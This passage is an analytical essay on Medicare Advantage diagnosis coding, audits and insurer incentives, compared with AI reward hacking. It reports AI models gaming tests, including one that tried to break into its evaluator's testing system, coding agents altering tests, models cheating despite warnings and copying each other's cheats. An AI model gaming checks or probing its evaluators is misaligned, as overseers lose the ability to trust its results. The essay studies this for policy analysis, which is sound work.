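Reading records faster would remove only part of the delay in these audits. If CMS took the largest sample, 200 members, from each of 550 contracts for all seven payment years from 2018 to 2024, it would have to check 770,000 members. Suppose each has five records and a coder reads 20 records a day. Forty coders would need about 19 years, but 2,000 coders could finish in roughly 96 working days without any AI. AI might help with the records, but most of the remaining delay would come from choosing contracts, collecting old records, hearing appeals and fighting lawsuits.

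The audits are also much smaller in scale than the insurers' chart reviews. Insurers sent CMS 88.8 million unlinked chart review records for 2023, while even the full expansion of the audits would sample at most 110,000 members a year, about one in 317. Such a small sample can matter to a program this large only if its results are extrapolated, which is why insurers have fought the extrapolation rules so hard.

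The contest between CMS and insurers appears to be escalating, though so far it has been mainly over rules. CMS proposed a tougher audit method in 2018, adopted it in 2023, announced audits of all insurers in 2025 and proposed further changes in 2026. Its forecast of recoveries rose from about half a billion dollars a year to $9 billion. The insurers' best-documented response is a lawsuit, which has been effective. Some insurers and vendors were using AI to choose charts by 2020, while in 2026 CMS was still asking which tools to buy.

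There isn't yet good evidence that either side's audit software is changing in response to the other's. The next rounds of audits could provide some if CMS publishes the rate of unsupported diagnoses by year. If that rate and coding intensity both fell, it would suggest that insurers were deleting bad codes. If the rate fell while coding intensity kept rising, insurers would more likely have learned to write notes that pass an audit.

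## How far the comparison with AI systems gaming a reward holds

If an insurer learns to write notes that pass an audit but its diagnoses become no more accurate, it has improved only its score. AI researchers call the same behavior in an AI system reward hacking. The reward is the score a developer uses to train or test the system, and the system hacks it by scoring well without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a coding agent might alter the test that checks its program instead of fixing the program.

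### How often AI systems do it

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of whether a model could break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of text. AISI had set up the task wrongly, so no solution existed. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing system. The attempt set off a security alert, but no information leaked. Every model AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models didn't cheat more often.

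The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

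Other tests give very different rates of cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, and the worst model cheated 13.9% of the time. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, the rates ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The tests probably differ much more than the two Claude versions do. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates because they depend on how much opportunity a test gives a model to cheat and on what the judges count as cheating. The inspector general's targeted audits of MA plans have the same limitation.

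### Comparing the parts

The table compares MA with a language model that a developer trains to earn a high score.

| | AI model in training | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Good answers or finished work | Members' expected need for care |
| Measure | A score from an automatic test or another AI model | Recorded diagnoses |
| Optimizer | The training procedure, which adjusts the model | The insurer, with its staff, contractors and software |
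| Overseer | The developer | CMS |
| Penalty | A lower score for any cheating the developer detects | Repayment, or up to three times the loss under the False Claims Act |
| Feedback | At every training step | Payment the next year, an audit years later |

The targets and measures correspond closely, because in both cases the overseer relies on a cheap measure of something expensive to observe. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions. They had a cheap AI judge score every answer and used a better judge only for occasional checks, because it cost 20 times as much. Similarly, CMS bases payment on every member's codes but has coders read the records of only a small sample.

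Insurers get feedback much more slowly than a model in training, but they need it less because CMS publishes its risk-adjustment coefficients. An insurer can calculate how much a heart failure diagnosis adds to its payment before looking for cases, whereas training relies on trial and error to find what scores well.

The comparison is weakest for the overseers. A developer can stop a training run that goes wrong and return to an earlier copy of the model, but CMS can only change the rules for an insurer that still has the staff, software and habits it built under the old ones.

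### When a higher score means worse answers

Because developers can't ask people to grade millions of answers, they often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a proxy reward is optimized too far. They used a large reward model in place of people, so they knew the "true" score of every answer, and trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies. As they optimized against a proxy, its score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell.

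One of their methods was to generate a number of answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method they found that

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual output, and it grows slowly as the number of answers to choose from increases. The number α is how much optimization helps at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values), the answer chosen from 10 has a true score of 0.83, the answer chosen from 148 reaches the peak of 1.00, and the answer chosen from 60,000 falls to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This suggests the decline is regular enough to forecast, at least in their setup.

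Later work found the same pattern with newer methods. In Yang and colleagues' main medical experiment, both judges' scores rose until about step 240 of training. The better judge's score then slipped from its peak of 31.2%, while the weaker judge's kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test cases, while its answers grew longer and used more citations and legal jargon. Those answers closely resemble the fuller medical notes that vendors sell as "audit-ready".

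A better proxy delays the decline, but improving it takes much more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise that gain by about 41%. Optimizing further than the data can support could make the answers worse.

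Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to a decline in true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a rise and then a fall in true quality inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks the answers perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm. Other proxies can make things worse from the start. The outcome depends on whether the errors are concentrated in the answers that optimization favors.

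### Whether Medicare has a turning point

Gao and colleagues could draw their curve because they had defined the true score themselves. A researcher studying Medicare would first have to choose what counts as true quality, and that choice would change the shape of the curve.

In the earlier example, 20% of a plan's members have a condition and doctors record it for 12%. If a search finds the real cases before adding false ones, the records become more accurate until the recorded rate reaches a turning point at 20%, and less accurate after that. But if traditional Medicare also records the condition at a rate of 12%, the overpayment starts with the first additional diagnosis. Searching then makes payment less accurate from the start, except in plans that record conditions at a lower rate than traditional Medicare.

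The published evidence shows recorded illness diverging from other measures of health, but it does not show a turning point. The study of corporate practices, for example, does not suggest that the records first became more accurate and then less accurate.

A researcher could look for a turning point by studying a disease that laboratory tests help define, such as chronic kidney disease, though no one appears to have done so. For each plan, they would count the members whose tests show the disease but who have no diagnosis, add those with a diagnosis that the tests contradict, and plot the total against the plan's coding intensity. Plans vary so widely in coding intensity that one year of data might be enough. If the total fell as coding intensity increased and then rose among the heaviest coders, the turning point would be where the rise began. The main difficulty is that plans influence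 who gets tested, so the researcher would need to test a random sample of members.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The insurer has a known motive, because it earns more when it records more diagnoses. Investigators can demand its training manuals and emails to see how it acted on that motive. Researchers have a harder time establishing an AI model's motive. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

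A firm that expects to lose money from sloppy searches for diagnoses will probably do fewer of them, but AI agents respond less predictably to penalties. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on a cybersecurity test. As the warnings became harsher, up to a threat of automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Some cheating also moved from searching the web for answers to probing the testing system, much as insurers could move diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews to linked ones.

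AI agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that in experiments with about 20,000 agents, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when a label marked it as rejected. Insurers copy each other too, and some buy UnitedHealth's insights into where to find diagnoses. But insurers have a financial reason to check whether a method survived an audit before adopting it.

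A more important difference is that the software in MA may not be hacking anything. A program that searches charts for heart failure might return only correct passages, and a coder might confirm each one correctly, while the insurer as a whole moves further from what CMS wants to pay for. The program would pass a test like Gray Swan's because it does what its user asked. The problem is how the insurer uses the program, and anyone who tested only the model would miss it.

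*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that most known reward hacking is benign and that changing the objective usually fixes it. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe. Medicare provides no evidence about that danger, because its losses are mostly financial and CMS rewrites the objective every few years.

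### Incentives or cheaper searches

Most of the coding gap is older than language models, so one could argue that the case is about incentives and that AI is incidental. On this view, CMS should correct what it pays for and needn't care which tools insurers use.

The opposing view is that the cost of searching charts determines how far an insurer follows its incentive. In the earlier example of 100,000 charts, cutting the cost of a review from $50 to $5 tripled the number of charts worth reviewing, with no change in the payment. If searching becomes nearly free, a payment formula that was tolerable when searching was expensive might become very costly.

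The incentive view explains the existing gap better, while the automation view is mostly a forecast. Insurers' own data could help distinguish the two. If cheap automation matters, insurers should be reviewing many more charts and finding fewer diagnoses per hundred, as in the example, where the yield falls from 8 to about 3. If reviews have become much cheaper but insurers still review the same charts, the automation view is wrong.

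Conditions that don't affect payment would provide another test. Protein-calorie malnutrition, for example, no longer raises payment under V28, but software can find it as easily as before. If clinics that adopted a new tool began recording more of the conditions that raise payment but no more of the others, while similar clinics without the tool changed little, that would mean the tool enlarges the effect of the incentive. If adopters recorded more of both kinds equally, better documentation would be the likelier explanation. If recording changed similarly at clinics with and without the tool, the tool would hardly matter.

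### The same pattern in hospital bills

Private insurers pay hospitals for many admissions by diagnosis-related group, a category with a set price. Secondary diagnoses that count as complications move the admission into a more expensive category, so here the hospital gains from additional codes and the insurer pays.

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) examines these claims for Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose 13 percentage points, from 46.8% to 59.8%, in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and 4.2 points in the rest. Wennberg and colleagues attribute to coding about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024.

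The best example cited is anemia from blood loss after childbirth. At hospitals where this diagnosis grew by more than 30%, it rose from 4.0% of maternity admissions to 12.3%, while blood transfusions rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. But those hospitals started well below the 7.9% recorded elsewhere, so about half of the increase could be catching up. Transfusions also wouldn't necessarily rise with diagnoses, since most women with the diagnosis in 2022 didn't get one and additional mild cases wouldn't need one.

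An audit of one hospital system provides stronger evidence. The diagnosis rose from 2.9% of maternity admissions to 23.5% in two years, and fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. If the audited cases were typical, the true rate was under 4.7%. But the audit covered a single extreme outlier, and the insurer that paid the bills carried it out.

The American Hospital Association (AHA) responds in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that hospitals are treating older and sicker patients and that AI makes coding more accurate. A provider expert quoted by HFMA (2026), an association of health care finance professionals, also credits better documentation. Sicker patients may explain part of the general rise, but they can't easily explain an eightfold jump at one hospital system when its neighbors barely changed. AHA is more persuasive in pointing out that some insurers are inconsistent,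 because they accuse hospitals of exaggerating illness but argue that their own members are sicker when their payments depend on it.

The link to AI rests mainly on timing. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* estimates that at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding, on top of the $663 million for inpatient care mentioned earlier. According to the association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, the researchers reviewed hospitals where the hospital or a vendor had disclosed using AI. But hospitals that buy coding software may already have been trying hardest to raise revenue. Wennberg and colleagues also cite studies showing that hospitals' coding intensity was rising between 2012 and 2019.

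The hospital evidence therefore supports the incentive view outside Medicare, where a different payer is involved and a different party does the coding. A private insurer is a faster overseer and can respond within weeks, but it profits from every payment it cuts, so it has a reason to make mistakes in its own favor. The AHA complains that some insurers automatically reduce payments for high-level care without reading the medical records, and that hospitals often win when they appeal.

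### Rewarding corrections in both directions

Other institutions that let an optimizer work on their measures could try to avoid Medicare's problems by rewarding it for removing errors as well as for adding what was missing. The MA case supports the reasoning behind this proposal, because an insurer currently gains by finding a missing code and loses by finding a wrong one.

CMS hasn't tried paying insurers to withdraw wrong codes, and a small reward wouldn't work. Suppose it let an insurer keep $200 for each $2,000 code it withdrew. In the hypothetical plan from the audit example, even an audit that is sure to happen recovers only 61% of the overpayment, so the insurer would expect to keep nearly $800 by leaving the code in place. A larger reward could lead insurers to submit wrong codes just to withdraw them later. It would be safer to score the insurer on a random sample of members and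 count missed and false diagnoses equally.

### A check the optimizer can't influence

This is the proposal the case supports best. The most convincing evidence about MA coding comes from laboratory results, prescriptions and deaths, none of which affected the payment. RADV audits provide weaker evidence because doctors and insurers can shape the notes that auditors read. Similarly, Yang and colleagues could see the decline in quality in their experiments only because they kept the better judge out of training.

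A check must have consequences to change anyone's behavior, but if it costs insurers money, they have a reason to influence it. CMS could have its own doctors examine a small random sample of members soon after diagnosis. An insurer would find it hard to prepare every member for such a visit. This approach has not been tested in MA.

CMS could also vary what it checks. Yang and colleagues tried something similar by removing a random 30% to 50% of the scoring criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut raised the score every time. On science questions, their largest model's true score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points when they used every criterion. The improvement is worthwhile for such a simple change, but most of the decline remained.

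### Random audits with penalties that scale

Audits deter an insurer only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. At the old rate of about 60 audits a year, CMS would have had to demand about 15 times the extrapolated repayment to remove the hypothetical plan's entire gain. If it audited every contract, 1.65 times would be enough.

These figures are a good reason to audit often, since a multiple of 15 would also magnify every mistake by CMS's coders. CMS could apply the multiple only to errors above the rate found in traditional Medicare, so that ordinary mistakes wouldn't trigger it. No one knows whether any of this would change insurers' behavior, because CMS has not yet collected extrapolated repayments on a large scale. The experiments with AI agents are another reason for caution, since the threat of failure reduced cheating but didn't end it.

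### Separating the finder from the beneficiary

CMS could require that the people who search for diagnoses gain nothing from finding them. This would weaken their incentive to exaggerate, but also their incentive to search. The closest thing to a test of this is traditional Medicare, where most doctors earn little by recording another condition and leave out many real ones.

The case more strongly supports a narrower rule against paying contractors or doctors a share of the money they bring in, the arrangement behind the DxID allegations. But even a contractor on a fixed fee may try to please the insurer that hired it to get its contract renewed. To avoid that, CMS would have to choose and pay the reviewers itself, which it has never done for the diagnoses that MA plans submit.
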